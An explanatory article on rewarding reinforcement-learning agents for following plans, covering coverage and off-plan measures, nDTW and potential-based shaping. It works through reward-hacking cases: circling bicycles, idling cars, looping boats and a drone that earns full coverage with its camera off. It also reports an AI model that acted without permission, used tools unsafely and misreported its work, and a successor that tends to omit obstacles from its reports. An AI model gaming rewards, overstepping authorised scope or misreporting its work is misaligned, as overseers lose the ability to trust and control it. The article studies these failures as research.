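# Rewarding agents for following a plan, and how they can game penalties for deviation

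## Plans, rewards and the reasons for keeping an agent to a plan

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Designers usually reward a result, such as a robot reaching a door, and leave the agent to find its own way there. They can also give the agent a plan before it acts, an ordered list of states to reach or steps to carry out. The agent then earns a progress reward for advancing along the plan and receives a deviation penalty, a negative reward, when the designer's checks detect that it has left the plan. Whether this works depends on how the designer measures progress and deviation, how large the penalty is relative to the reward the agent has already collected, and what the agent can do to collect the reward without following the plan as the designer intended.

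### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze, a warehouse floor or a computer with a web browser. At each step, the agent observes the current state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The result of an action may depend on chance. For example, a robot that tries to roll forward may slip sideways. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and an episode is one complete run from start to finish.

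Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey that applies these ideas to language models, give the standard definition of the return from time t onwards:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 counts in full, the same reward one step later counts as 0.9, and ten steps later it counts as about 0.35. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference, which works when episodes have a finite length. Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, the goal of training is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many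 possible runs.

G(t) contains only rewards that come after time t, which is important for penalties. The rewards the agent has already earned are the same for every action it might take now, so they don't affect the comparison between actions.

The same vocabulary applies to language models with some translation. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one full response. Each new state is the old text with the chosen token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when a checker or another model scores it, and γ is commonly 1. A single score for a thousand-token response gives little information about which tokens helped, which is one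 reason designers add rewards for intermediate steps.

### What a plan asks for beyond the goal

An agent can reach a goal by any route the environment allows, so following a plan is a stricter requirement than reaching the goal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Plan Execution*, Montesino Valle and Cashmore trained agents to move one square at a time on an eight-by-eight grid, from the top left corner to a goal somewhere in the bottom right quarter. A planner, which is a search program that computes a course of action from a model of the world, worked out the route in advance. The planner's map had between 4 and 16 randomly placed obstacles that were absent when the agent ran, so the plan included unnecessary detours. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal has no reason to make those detours, whereas an agent that follows the plan makes them.

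The imaginary obstacles represented both errors in the planner's model and the preferences of the person who made the plan. The agent's observations did not distinguish the two. A detour that looks pointless from the agent's position may result from an inaccurate map, or it may be the whole reason someone made the plan.

An ordinary policy picks an action from the state alone. Montesino Valle and Cashmore gave their policy a second input, the next five positions in the plan, so the same trained agent could carry out a different plan in each episode. They contrast this with earlier work in which a plan mainly helps the agent learn, or in which learning speeds up the planner's search.

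An agent can leave its plan without choosing to. In one scenario, each action had a 10% chance of moving the agent to a random position in the three-by-three area around it. Another scenario placed real obstacles on the map, which could make planned squares unreachable, and a third deleted an action from the plan before the agent received it. "Deviation" therefore has to cover any state or action that the plan does not prescribe, whether the agent chose it or the environment caused it. The plan does not specify what to do after a deviation, even for an agent that is trying to follow it. The agent can go back for the squares it missed, which protects its coverage (the share of the planned states that it visited), or rejoin the plan further on, which may limit its off-plan share (the share of the states it visited that are not in the plan).

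### Why keep an agent to a plan

The most general reason for keeping an agent to a plan is that people can inspect the plan beforehand. Montesino Valle and Cashmore start from this point. They argue that learned policies cope well with unpredictable environments but make decisions that are often hard to predict, while planning produces behaviour that people can follow and explain but performs worse under uncertainty. A supervisor can read a ten-step plan, strike out the fourth step and approve the rest. This approval is useful only to the extent that the agent follows the plan, because it doesn't cover steps the agent adds on its own.

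A plan can also include preferences that the reward omits. A preference may be missing from the planner's model or the reward function because nobody thought to write it down, or because it is hard to express as a number. An organisation's standard operating procedures are a familiar example of plans that include such preferences. A hospital might route a delivery robot around a ward where patients sleep in the afternoon. If the reward depends only on the delivery, only the route reflects this preference, and an agent that takes a shorter route through the ward violates it.

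Other agents may rely on the plan too. When several robots share a floor and have agreed on their paths, each reduces the risk of interference by staying close to its own. Departing from the plan can do harm even when it is better by that robot's own measure. For example, a robot that reaches a crossing early may meet another that was scheduled to have the crossing to itself. In some tasks, the goal is to make the planned visits. Montesino Valle and Cashmore mention fire detection and search and rescue, where the agent should make every planned observation even if that takes extra moves.

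These reasons for keeping an agent to a plan rest on plausible cases, not measured benefits, and following the plan does not serve the same purpose in all of them. A rescue drone that wanders between its observation points has still done its work if it makes every observation, but a warehouse robot that wanders in the same way may have blocked three other robots.

Concern about keeping capable agents within what someone has authorised recently affected a commercial release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking for the user's permission and sometimes tried to use external tools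 or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off for developers, who want a model to stay within scope but also to avoid "laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Anyone who sets a deviation penalty faces a similar trade-off, because an agent under a heavy penalty may stop at the first obstacle that the plan does not cover.

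OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose launch is covered in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of the safety tests, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Nothing in these accounts links the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra to rewards for following a plan. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that OpenAI still meant to investigate what had caused the regression. The scope of what an agent is authorised to do is also looser than a plan, which lists the steps it is to take and their order. The case is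 relevant to the motive for plan-based rewards but provides no evidence on whether they work.

### Extra reward as a learning aid and as a specification

Reward shaping means adding rewards to those of the task to speed up or steer learning. Speeding up and steering are different aims, but they are easy to confuse because a designer may use the same list of steps and the same unit of reward per step for both.

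A robot might earn a reward only when it reaches a goal fifty steps away. Early in training it acts more or less at random and may almost never arrive, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Small rewards at landmarks along a sensible route give it feedback sooner. The plan here is an aid to learning, so if the trained robot ends up taking a quicker route that ignores the landmarks, the designer has lost nothing and may well be pleased. The designer does need assurance that the extra rewards do not change which policy is best. The standard method for this is potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a score and makes each added reward the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one.

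A designer who wants the agent to keep to the plan needs rewards and penalties that change the best policy wherever the plan and the task's own reward disagree. Suppose the task gives a reward of 10 units on arrival, the plan takes ten steps, a shortcut takes six, and γ is 0.9. The return at the outset is then about 5.9 for the shortcut (10 × 0.9⁵) and about 3.9 for the plan (10 × 0.9⁹). To make the plan the better choice, the extra rewards and penalties must favour it by more than 2 units of return. Shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, a guarantee that would reassure a designer in the robot's case, would here leave the shortcut as the better choice, however many landmarks it rewards.

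A practical test of the plan's purpose is whether the designer would keep a trained agent that reaches the goal sooner by leaving the plan. If so, the plan was a learning aid, but if the designer would train the agent further, the plan was part of the specification. Enforcing a plan through rewards raises the question of penalties, though it may also speed up learning because these rewards arrive more often than a reward at the goal.

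### Gaming, and a ten-step example

When a reward is meant to enforce a behaviour, it matters whether an agent can earn the reward without behaving that way. Gaming, also known as reward hacking, is raising the measured reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a courier firm that wants its parcels delivered might pay drivers for each delivery attempt they log. Drivers could then log more attempts by leaving "sorry we missed you" cards without ringing the bell, and fewer parcels would arrive. A driver who does this presumably knows it is dishonest. A reinforcement learning agent can learn the equivalent behaviour with no notion of cheating, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the return.

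Rewards for following a plan can also be gamed, and Montesino Valle and Cashmore point to a risk in each of the two schedules they used. A reward given only at the final planned state could lead the agent to skip steps on the way, and a reward at every step could lead it to repeat planned states and never finish. One of their rewards gives the agent 1/n whenever it is in a planned state, where n is the number of states in the plan. With ten states and no discounting, an agent that follows the plan once receives a total of 1, while an agent that makes fifty moves back and forth between two neighbouring planned squares receives 5.

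Even when the designer has prevented the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, the agent may still earn more reward by leaving the plan. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a plan has ten steps and the agent earns one unit of reward the first time it completes each step. At a single point along the way, an action outside the plan becomes available that gives 4 units immediately, but an agent that takes it cannot return to the plan. The table compares taking the action with staying on the plan, depending on how far the agent has got when the action becomes available.

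| Steps already completed | Return from finishing the plan, γ = 1 | Return from finishing the plan, γ = 0.9 | Return from the tempting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5.22 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.10 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.44 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.71 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Without discounting, the agent earns more by staying on the plan through the fifth step, the same either way after the sixth, and more by leaving from the seventh on. With γ = 0.9, leaving is already better after the sixth step, because discounting reduces the value of the plan's later steps but not of the immediate 4 units. The reward the agent has already earned doesn't affect the choice. After seven steps it keeps its 7 units either way, and would earn 3 more by staying or 4 more by leaving. The incentive to follow the plan therefore comes only from the progress rewards the agent has yet to earn, so it is weakest near the end,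 when leaving may do as much harm as ever.

Progress rewards give an agent even less reason to stay on the plan if it can leave and come back. Without discounting, an agent that leaves, collects the 4 units and then resumes where it left off earns 14, against 10 for an agent that never left. If γ = 0.9 and the detour delays the plan by one step, the delay reduces the return by at most about 0.65 units. A deviation penalty subtracts reward for the departure itself. If it is a clawback penalty, which takes back some or all of the progress reward already given, the agent's 7 units matter to the decision again, since it now keeps them only by staying on the plan.

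## What counts as following a plan

A designer has to choose a measure of how closely a run followed the plan before rewarding progress or penalising deviation. Montesino Valle and Cashmore define two measures, coverage and off-plan share, and argue that the two often conflict, so the choice between them depends on the domain. The choice also affects what the agent learns, because the designer turns the measure into a reward.

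### Coverage and off-plan share

Let P be the set of states in the plan and V the set of states the agent visited. Then:

coverage = (number of states in both P and V) / (number of states in P)

off-plan share = (number of states in V but not in P) / (number of states in V)

A perfect run has a coverage of 1 and an off-plan share of 0. The same behaviour achieves both when nothing unexpected happens, but the measures diverge once something pushes the agent off its route.

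Montesino Valle and Cashmore illustrate this with two runs of one plan. In the first, the agent goes back for every planned state it missed, which gives a coverage of 1.0 and an off-plan share of 0.5. In the second, it returns quickly to the route and leaves some planned states unvisited, which gives a coverage of 0.6 and an off-plan share of 0.4. If the plan had ten states, the first run could have visited all ten and ten others, and the second could have visited six planned states and four others. The first run is better on coverage but worse on off-plan share.

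An agent can easily do well on either measure alone. On an eight-by-eight grid with a ten-state plan, an agent that visits all 64 squares has full coverage but an off-plan share of 0.84. An agent that never leaves a planned starting square has an off-plan share of 0 but a coverage of 0.1. Search engines involve the same trade-off between recall, which corresponds to coverage, and precision, which corresponds to one minus the off-plan share.

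Both formulas count each state once, however long the agent stays there. An agent that goes back and forth between two squares beside the route for fifty moves therefore adds only two off-plan states, even though Montesino Valle and Cashmore describe the off-plan share as time spent away from the plan.

Off-plan share can also favour a shortcut over a complete but untidy run. Suppose a plan goes two squares right, two down, two right, two up and two right, so that it visits ten squares after the start. An agent that heads straight for the goal visits five of the planned squares and one other, for an off-plan share of 1/6, or 0.17. A second agent visits all ten planned squares but strays onto three others, for an off-plan share of 3/13, or 0.23. The shortcut gets the lower, and so better, score even though it skips the entire detour. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021),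 a review of agents that act on instructions in words, lists among its requirements for path measures that straying from the path and then following it should score better than cutting it short. Coverage meets this requirement in the example, and off-plan share does not. The review also describes a combined measure, which multiplies coverage by a score that falls when the agent's path is longer or shorter than the reference.

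### Distance and order

The basic versions of both measures treat a miss by one square the same as a miss by seven, so Montesino Valle and Cashmore add versions that use distance. Distance-based coverage is the average of 1/(1 + d) over all planned states, where d is the distance from the planned state to the nearest state the agent visited. A planned square that the agent reached contributes 1, and one that it missed by a single square contributes 1/2. An agent that walks beside a straight route, always one square away, therefore has a coverage of 0.5 instead of the 0 it gets in the basic version. The other measure becomes the average distance from each visited state to the nearest planned state, with no upper limit.

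The grid-world distance is the straight-line distance between coordinates, which can mislead near a wall. Two squares on opposite sides of the wall count as close even if the agent needs a dozen moves to get from one to the other. Outside a grid, a state may be a list of facts, such as which doors are open and what the robot is holding. Montesino Valle and Cashmore compare only the facts that actions can change and leave a general definition of distance to future work.

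Neither version takes account of order. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, developed a measure that does. Dynamic time warping matches the points of two paths in sequence, allowing one point to match several on the other path but never going backwards, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance. Their normalised score, nDTW, is

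nDTW = exp(−D / (n × h))

where D is that smallest total, n is the number of points in the reference path and h is the distance from the goal within which a run counts as successful. Identical paths score 1, and the score approaches 0 as they diverge.

They also asked nine people to imagine telling a robot to follow a given route, and to rank simulated paths by which they would prefer it to take. One of the alternatives they tested, average deviation, is defined the same way as the distance-based off-plan measure. nDTW agreed with people's rankings better than average deviation did in 254 comparisons and worse in 12. Against coverage combined with a length score, nDTW did better in 162 comparisons and worse in 46. This is good evidence that order and completeness matter to people when they judge whether a robot took the route they gave it, at least for simple paths on a map. nDTW remains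 in use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes it, along with a version that gives zero to runs that end too far from the goal.

### Payment at the end and at each step

Montesino Valle and Cashmore turned each measure into two rewards. In the table, n is the number of planned states, d is the distance to the nearest planned state in the agent's view, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

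| Measure behind the reward | Payment on reaching the final planned state | Payment at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage of the whole run | 1/n in a planned state, otherwise 0 |
| Off-plan share | 1 minus the off-plan share | 1/(d + ε) |

The shortcut example suggests when an agent rewarded at the end would gain by skipping planned states. Without discounting, following the plan earns 1 under either end reward, while the shortcut earns 0.5 for coverage and 0.83 for off-plan share, so skipping loses reward. Discounting favours the shortcut because its reward arrives four steps earlier. With γ = 0.9, following the plan is worth 0.39 at the outset, while the shortcut is worth 0.30 under the coverage reward and 0.49 under the off-plan reward. Skipping is therefore the better choice under the off-plan reward, until γ rises above about 0.96.

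The coverage reward, one of the two given at each step, allows the back-and-forth loop described earlier. Designers can prevent this loop by rewarding each state only once.

Under the inverse-distance reward, an agent that always had the whole plan in view could collect more by standing still. It could stop on any planned square, where d is 0, and collect 1/ε at every step, or 10 units if ε = 0.1. The moving view prevents this because it starts with the state after the one the agent last reached. Once the agent is on a planned square, the nearest square still in view is normally one move away, so an agent that stays put receives 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.91 a step.

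Standing still therefore earns much less than it would with a fixed view, but it still earns some reward. Whether moving on earns more depends on the order of two steps, which the formula doesn't specify. If the program moves the view forward before it computes the reward, each new square earns the same 0.91 as standing still. Assuming that the episode ends at the final planned state, the agent then does best by never getting there. If the program computes the reward first, each new square earns 10, so the agent has a strong incentive to advance. Even then, it could stop just short of the final square, where eleven steps of waiting earn as much as finishing would. Enough discounting can remove the incentive to wait. Waiting forever is worth about 9.1 with γ = 0.9, less than the 10 for finishing, but about 91 with γ = 0.99.

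The grid-world agent has no action for standing still, but it could earn nearly as much by moving back and forth beside a straight stretch of the plan. Each square it visited would be one square from a planned square it had not yet reached, so it would earn 0.91 per step without making progress.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of idling in simulated cars. The cars earned an established reward for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation computed by hand-written rules. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car collected reward for as long as it waited there. Some of the trained cars stayed put through green lights to wait for the next red one. In many training runs, the cars eventually stopped doing this, though the final cars still slowed down as they approached green lights. In another experiment, with more data in each training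 update, training got stuck on policies that did not drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car still had a good position and orientation.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on the share of the route completed at each step, with reductions for infractions. The total available for a route is fixed, so the car gains nothing by waiting. With the larger updates, the new reward produced a driving score of 38 out of 100, against 2 for the old one. But with the smaller updates, the old reward did better, at 34 against 21. Rewarding closeness to a desired state gives the agent frequent guidance, which can help it learn even when the same reward encourages idling. The new reward also requires less than following a detailed plan, because the car still decides how to drive the route.

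### Results in the grid world

Montesino Valle and Cashmore trained an agent with each of their four rewards in each of four environments. One environment had random moves, one had blocked squares, and one had an action missing from the plan. The fourth combined all three faults, with random moves half as frequent. They trained each agent for 5 million moves using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes, measuring coverage, off-plan share and whether the agent reached the final state.

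| Training environment | Reward with the best results | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Coverage, at the end, on all three measures | Except with inverse distance, agents averaged 75% coverage and less than 40% off plan |
| Blocked squares | Coverage, at each step, on all three measures | No other reward gave more than 50% coverage, and agents were off plan more than half the time |
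| Missing action | The off-plan rewards, on all three measures | The agent with the end payment for coverage got lost about half the time |
| All faults combined | Coverage, at each step, on coverage in tests with each fault | Every agent did worse than after training on a single fault |

A reward for coverage produced a lower off-plan share than the rewards designed to reduce that share, both with random moves and with blocked squares. Montesino Valle and Cashmore suggest that, for random moves, this is because actions in the grid world are reversible. An agent knocked off its route can collect the planned squares most efficiently by returning at once, which also keeps its off-plan share low. Coverage and off-plan share therefore conflict only mildly in this setting.

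Where actions have lasting effects, an agent that leaves the route may be unable to return to it. *RoboRecover* (2026), a test of whether robots can resume a task after something goes wrong, counts a state as recoverable if the original instruction and success criterion still apply and some policy could still complete the task. Almost any position on an open grid is recoverable by this definition, but the state after a robot has smashed the glass it was carrying is not. When returning is difficult or impossible, a coverage reward gives an agent much less reason to stay near the route, and the advantage seen on the grid might disappear.

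The results only partly match the incentives worked out above. The agent with the inverse-distance reward did worst with random moves, as expected if it hovered near the plan, but agents with off-plan rewards did best when an action was missing. The agent that got lost after a missing action sometimes repeated states, even though its reward came only at the end and repetition earned it nothing. This looks more like incomplete learning than gaming, and Montesino Valle and Cashmore attribute it to bias in training that better settings might correct. A reward function may contain an exploit that the agent doesn't find in 5 million moves.

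They also trained the agent with views of one, five and eleven planned states in the environment with blocked squares, and five worked best. A view of one state gave the agent little help in rejoining the plan beyond an obstacle, while eleven, about the length of an average plan, made the input more complex and would have needed more training.

The experiment, which appeared in a workshop paper, is small. It covers one kind of grid, four reversible moves and short plans. There are 18 agents, one for each combination of reward and environment plus two for the test of the view, so each result comes from a single training run. The 10,000 evaluation episodes measure one trained agent's behavior precisely, but they don't measure how much another run with the same reward would differ. That variation can be large. When Jaeger and colleagues repeated their training five times, the standard deviation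 of the driving score was 7 points for the old reward and 11 for the new one at the smaller update size. The grid-world rankings are best read as showing that the reward for a measure may not be the best way to improve it.

### Later agents that execute plans

Many newer agents receive a plan, but their designers reward them mainly for the result. *WebAnchor* (2026) trains a web-research agent to follow a plan, yet its executor earns 1 for a final answer that exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent a plan as input and scores the plan by how often the agent succeeds with it. Both systems reward only success, so an agent that ignored the plan and succeeded would lose no reward. In robotics, *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train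 an executor on subgoals from a planner, an approach found earlier in *Learning to Execute* (2021). *PilotRL* (2025) is an exception because it includes a score for adherence in the reward of a language-model agent.

Navigation research offers a more direct test of rewarding adherence. Ilharco and colleagues trained one agent with a reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, and another with a reward for each gain in nDTW, a measure of how closely the agent's path matches the reference path. On winding routes, the second agent scored 30.4% on nDTW and the first scored 26.9%, while their success rates were almost the same (28.5% for the second and 28.7% for the first). The improvement in nDTW was modest, and an agent that moved at random scored 18.5%. The two trained agents also received different rewards at the end of the episode, so the change in the step reward may not account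 for the whole difference.

In *ActiveVLN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded path similarity at the end, and their agent reached the goal less often. It succeeded in 48.1% of episodes when the reward depended on success alone. The rate fell to 46.3% when they split the reward 3 to 1 between success and nDTW, and to 44.4% with splits of 2 to 1 and 1 to 1. They conclude that too much emphasis on path similarity can get in the way of reaching the goal. However, the total weight was fixed, so every increase for nDTW also reduced the reward for success. The comparison does not include the agents' nDTW scores, so it doesn't show how much more closely they followed the path. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so together they don't clearly show whether it is better to give the reward at each step or at the end.

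### Hard cases for any measure

An agent can visit the right states in the wrong order. If a plan sends a robot clockwise around a pillar through eight squares and back to its starting point, but the robot goes anticlockwise, its coverage is 1.0 and its off-plan share is 0. Its nDTW is only about 0.39 with a success distance of 1.33 squares. Whether the lower score is fair depends on why the designer chose the direction. Direction may not matter on an inspection round, but it matters a great deal in a one-way corridor.

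In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) score language-model agents on whether they completed the steps of their plans, and separately check whether they did all the steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between. When only the prompt held agents to their plans, between 12% and 68% of runs passed the order check, depending on the model and the task. Because a single mistake fails the run, the check is harder to pass on longer plans. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it passes 59% of the time on a five-step plan and 35% on a ten-step one.

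An agent can also take the planned action without reaching the planned state, as when a robot tries to roll forward and slips sideways. A measure that compares actions counts this as adherence, while one that compares states counts it as a deviation. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) gives the example of a plan to put a candle in a basket without first opening the basket. A checker that looks only at the goal may partly accept the result, so the system also records an error for any action that was not possible when attempted. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) instead compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence, and acknowledges that its scores do not assess changes to the environment or recovery from errors.

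The hardest case to detect may be a step that the agent performs in name only. For example, a fire-watch drone that is supposed to take pictures can fly to every observation point with its camera off and still get full coverage, because the measure records only its position. Plans written in words leave more room for this. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a language model that scores adherence to treat a missing or incomplete step as a failure even if the final output is good, but the model still needs evidence that the step took place. A designer can help by writing steps whose results are easy to check, such as "send a photograph from each point" instead of "visit each point", but the agent then has a reason to send any photograph that passes the check.

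## Rewarding progress so that it cannot be collected twice

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to steer a bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's slides on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

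The slides reduce the problem to four positions in a row, the last of them next to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, each move between positions earns −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 106, but going back and forth 100 times first earns 206.

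*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in the computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted a boat to finish a race as quickly as possible and gave the agent an extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. These blocks marked a sensible route, much like the steps of a plan. But the agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, because that was the best policy under the reward.

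A smaller bonus would have prevented the loop in the row of four positions. Two moves subtract 2 from the agent's total reward, so going back and forth lowers the total whenever the bonus is below 2. In other environments, even a very small bonus for progress can do a lot of damage.

### How a small payment can stop an agent halfway

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an environment with three states. In the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to an intermediate state, where it can stay or move on to the goal. From the goal it always returns to the common state. The true reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and a large number M at the goal, and the agent should maximize its average true reward per step.

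If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the designer replaces the −1 with a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward at the goal, to encourage progress. A full round now earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best agent under the new reward enters the intermediate state and never leaves, so it gets the lowest possible true reward. Even a reward of 1 would have this effect, because a full round would then earn only 0.99 per step.

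Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward that the state makes possible. They prove that in this environment, however small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state environment, and they leave a broader theorem to future work. They expect the same problem wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states with high reward but can easily revisit, or remain in, a state on the way to them.

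In many plans, the goal ends the episode and so can be reached only once, while nothing may stop an agent from lingering at a waypoint. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Its reward function, which researchers had trained from data, gave high reward for climbing the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

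### Paying for the change in a score

The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The score of a state s is called its potential, Φ(s). For an agent with a plan, the potential could be the number of steps completed. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward, the shaping reward

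F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, F is the new potential minus the old one. In Klassen's row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for every move forward and subtract 3 from the reward for every move back. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2 in total, the same as without shaping.

The same cancellation happens on every route. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

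[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends disappears. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is also −Φ(s₀) for a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γᵀ then shrinks towards zero. In both cases, the total depends only on the starting state, so the agent's route does not change it.

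### A detour and a wait

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with potential 5 to a state with potential 3, then returns. The first move earns 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3. The second earns 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, which is discounted to 1.35 because it comes one step later. The detour therefore earns −0.95 in total.

An agent that waits for two steps in the state with potential 5 earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step. The second −0.5 is discounted to −0.45, so the total is again −0.95. If the agent instead takes a detour in the other direction, to a state with potential 7 and back, it earns 1.3 for the first move and −2.25 for the second after discounting, which also totals −0.95.

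When the agent loses progress, the shaping reward penalizes it to offset the reward it received for making that progress. With γ = 1, the penalty and the reward are equal in size. With discounting they differ, as 2.3 and 1.5 do here, but the difference only reflects when the agent receives each one.

For the same reason, the 0.95 is not a penalty for wasting time. An agent that goes directly from the state with potential 5 to the end of the episode has a shaping total of −5. An agent that first wastes two steps loses 0.95 and then the same 5, discounted to 4.05 because that loss starts two steps later. The total is −5 either way, so any incentive to hurry has to come from the task's own reward.

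### What the theorem proves

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Klassen's slides give the proof, which takes only a few lines.

Let Q(s, a) be the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. In the original task,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

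where R is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms before the maximum are the task's reward plus the shaping reward. The equation therefore has the same form as the first one, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) is the best expected return in the shaped task. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it cannot change which action has the highest value.

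This kind of shaping also lowers the expected return of a non-optimal policy from s by exactly Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) notes that Ng and his colleagues also showed the converse, that no other kind of shaping can guarantee unchanged optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

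The theorem holds for any potential, however badly chosen. In the three-state environment, a designer could give the intermediate state a potential of 5 and the other two zero. With no discounting, the agent would gain 5 on entering the intermediate state, lose 5 on leaving and get nothing extra while it stayed. Its average reward per step would still be 0.97 for moving on and −1 for staying.

The contrast is sharpest when the designer knows the value of every state. Klassen notes that value would make an excellent potential, since every state in the shaped task would then have an optimal return of zero, which makes learning easy. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent that receives the value of each state it is in as its reward adopts the worst policy in their environment. With ε = 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01. Both cases use the same state values, but when value is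 the potential, the agent earns only the changes between them.

### Why the agent still has no lasting reason to follow the plan

Potential-based shaping therefore suits a plan that is a learning aid, but not one that is part of the specification. In the earlier example of a ten-step plan and a six-step shortcut, it adds the same −Φ(s₀) to both returns, so the shortcut stays ahead by about 2 units whatever potentials the designer chooses.

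The next table compares three rules that give one unit of reward per step on a ten-step plan, without discounting. In the middle column, the agent loses five steps of progress and has to regain them. In the last column, it reaches the goal without first completing any planned step, and the first two rules give it no reward for arriving.

| Rule for the extra reward | Follows the plan once | Goes back five steps and repeats them | Reaches the goal by another route |
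|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for every step forward | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| One unit the first time the agent completes each step | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Change in potential, with the goal set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

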